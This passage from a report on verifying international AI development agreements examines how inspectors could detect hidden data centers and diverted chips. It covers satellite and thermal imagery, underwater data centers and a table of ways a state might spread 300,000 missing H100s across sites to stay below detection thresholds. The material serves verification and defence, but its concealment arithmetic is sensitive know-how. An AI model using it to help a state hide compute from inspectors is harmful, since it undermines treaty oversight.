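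They equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). By Parshall's figures, which include cooling, 10 MW would run either about 6,000 H100s or about 10,000 H100e of air-cooled Blackwells.

The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about searching for unknown data centers. It reports that even very large data centers can look too generic to identify unless analysts already know their locations, and that automated detection is still mostly conceptual. This doesn't necessarily contradict Clymer's result, because recognizing known data centers in a sample is easier than searching a whole country, where a classifier may also flag thousands of factories and warehouses.

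Satellite images are better for tracking construction at known sites. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August. Analysts already knew the location of this site, and Epoch AI likewise uses images mainly to study data centers it already knows about.

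Thermal images could show whether a building is in use. SatVu (2025), a thermal-imaging company, published a 3.5-meter-resolution image that it says shows activity at a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. That site is one of the largest data centers in the United States, so the image is weak evidence that thermal imaging can find small ones. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a building that stays in a narrow temperature range all day may contain running computers, but satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.

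All these limits weaken if someone deliberately hides the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They think sites at the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal, but stress that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment.

### Underwater data centers

A state could hide a data center's cooling equipment by putting the data center in the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model this way with 100,000 H100e, and finds it technically possible but very impractical.

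Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing undersea cables can carry, and 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed, each drawing about 2 MW. Microsoft's best-known experimental pod, which spent two years on the seabed off Scotland, drew 0.24 MW.

Maintenance is the main obstacle. Faults often interrupt large training runs, as Meta found with Llama 3, and many require someone to reseat a connector or clean a cable. Nobody can do that inside a sealed pod without raising it. The operator would need many spare chips and connections, and training would take longer.

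A working underwater cluster would be hard to detect. In a current of at least 0.17 meters per second, it would warm the sea by no more than about 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In a calm lake the rise would be at least 0.7°C, so a cheater would avoid lakes. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 km away, so the microphones would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

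Construction would be easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster would need. Inspectors could track those ships and watch the shipyards that can build the pods. But if a state laid the cable before an agreement began, the work might look like an ordinary commercial project.

Teague and colleagues think a cheater would more likely use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians and deliveries attract little attention. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for such sites through the suppliers of specialized data center equipment other than chips. Those suppliers' records could reveal a project even if its chips were missing from the inventory.

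### What 300,000 missing chips could do

A chip balance puts an upper bound on how many chips could be missing, whether or not they are running. Electricity data and satellite images can be used to estimate the most chips that could be running at one site, but they can't detect chips in storage.

Suppose the chip inventory for a country like the United States is too uncertain to rule out a diversion of 300,000 H100s. Running them all would take 480 MW, assuming 1.6 kW per chip including cooling. The table shows how a cheater might arrange them.

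| Arrangement | Power per site | What physical checks could show |
|---|---|---|
| All in storage | Almost none | Nothing |
| 1 site of 300,000 | 480 MW | Very hard to conceal |
| 30 sites of 10,000 | 16 MW | Images could find them unless the operator disguised them |
| About 150 sites of 2,048 | 3.3 MW | Too small for the classifier, but fewer than 1,000 possible hosts |
| 18,750 sites of 16 | 26 kW | Nothing in images, and about 235,000 possible hosts |

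If the 300,000 chips were in one building, they could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about seven weeks. If physical checks kept every hidden site below 10,000 chips, a single site would need at least four years for the same run. To finish sooner, the cheater would have to connect several sites. Running all 300,000 chips in groups of 2,048 would involve at least one in seven of the possible hosts.

But the cheater doesn't need to run them all. Parshall calculates that 12 sites of 2,048 chips each, with enough memory and fast enough connections, could finish the same run within two years. They would use only about 25,000 of the missing chips, and each site would be too small for the classifier to find reliably. If inspectors knew the size of the sites and never overlooked one during a visit, 77 random inspections a year would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 12 within two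 years.

The physical checks would therefore make a fast run much harder to hide than a slow one. They would also catch some diversions that the balance missed. Suppose the balance had a 50% chance of exposing a particular diversion and the physical checks had an independent 60% chance. Both would miss it only 20% of the time. If the chips were in storage, the physical checks could not find them, and the diversion would go undetected half the time.

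Stored chips could still be dangerous if their owner could install them quickly. Inspectors should therefore look for buildings with more power and cooling than their declared chips need. This spare capacity takes longer to build than chips take to move, and it is often visible in satellite images.

Undeclared chips could also run in declared data centers, where high power use is expected. At a one-gigawatt campus, a 5% error in accounting for power use would be 50 MW, enough for about 31,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that new data centers contain no hidden rooms. Inspectors would also need to meter the power going to each part of the building and compare the chips there with the register.
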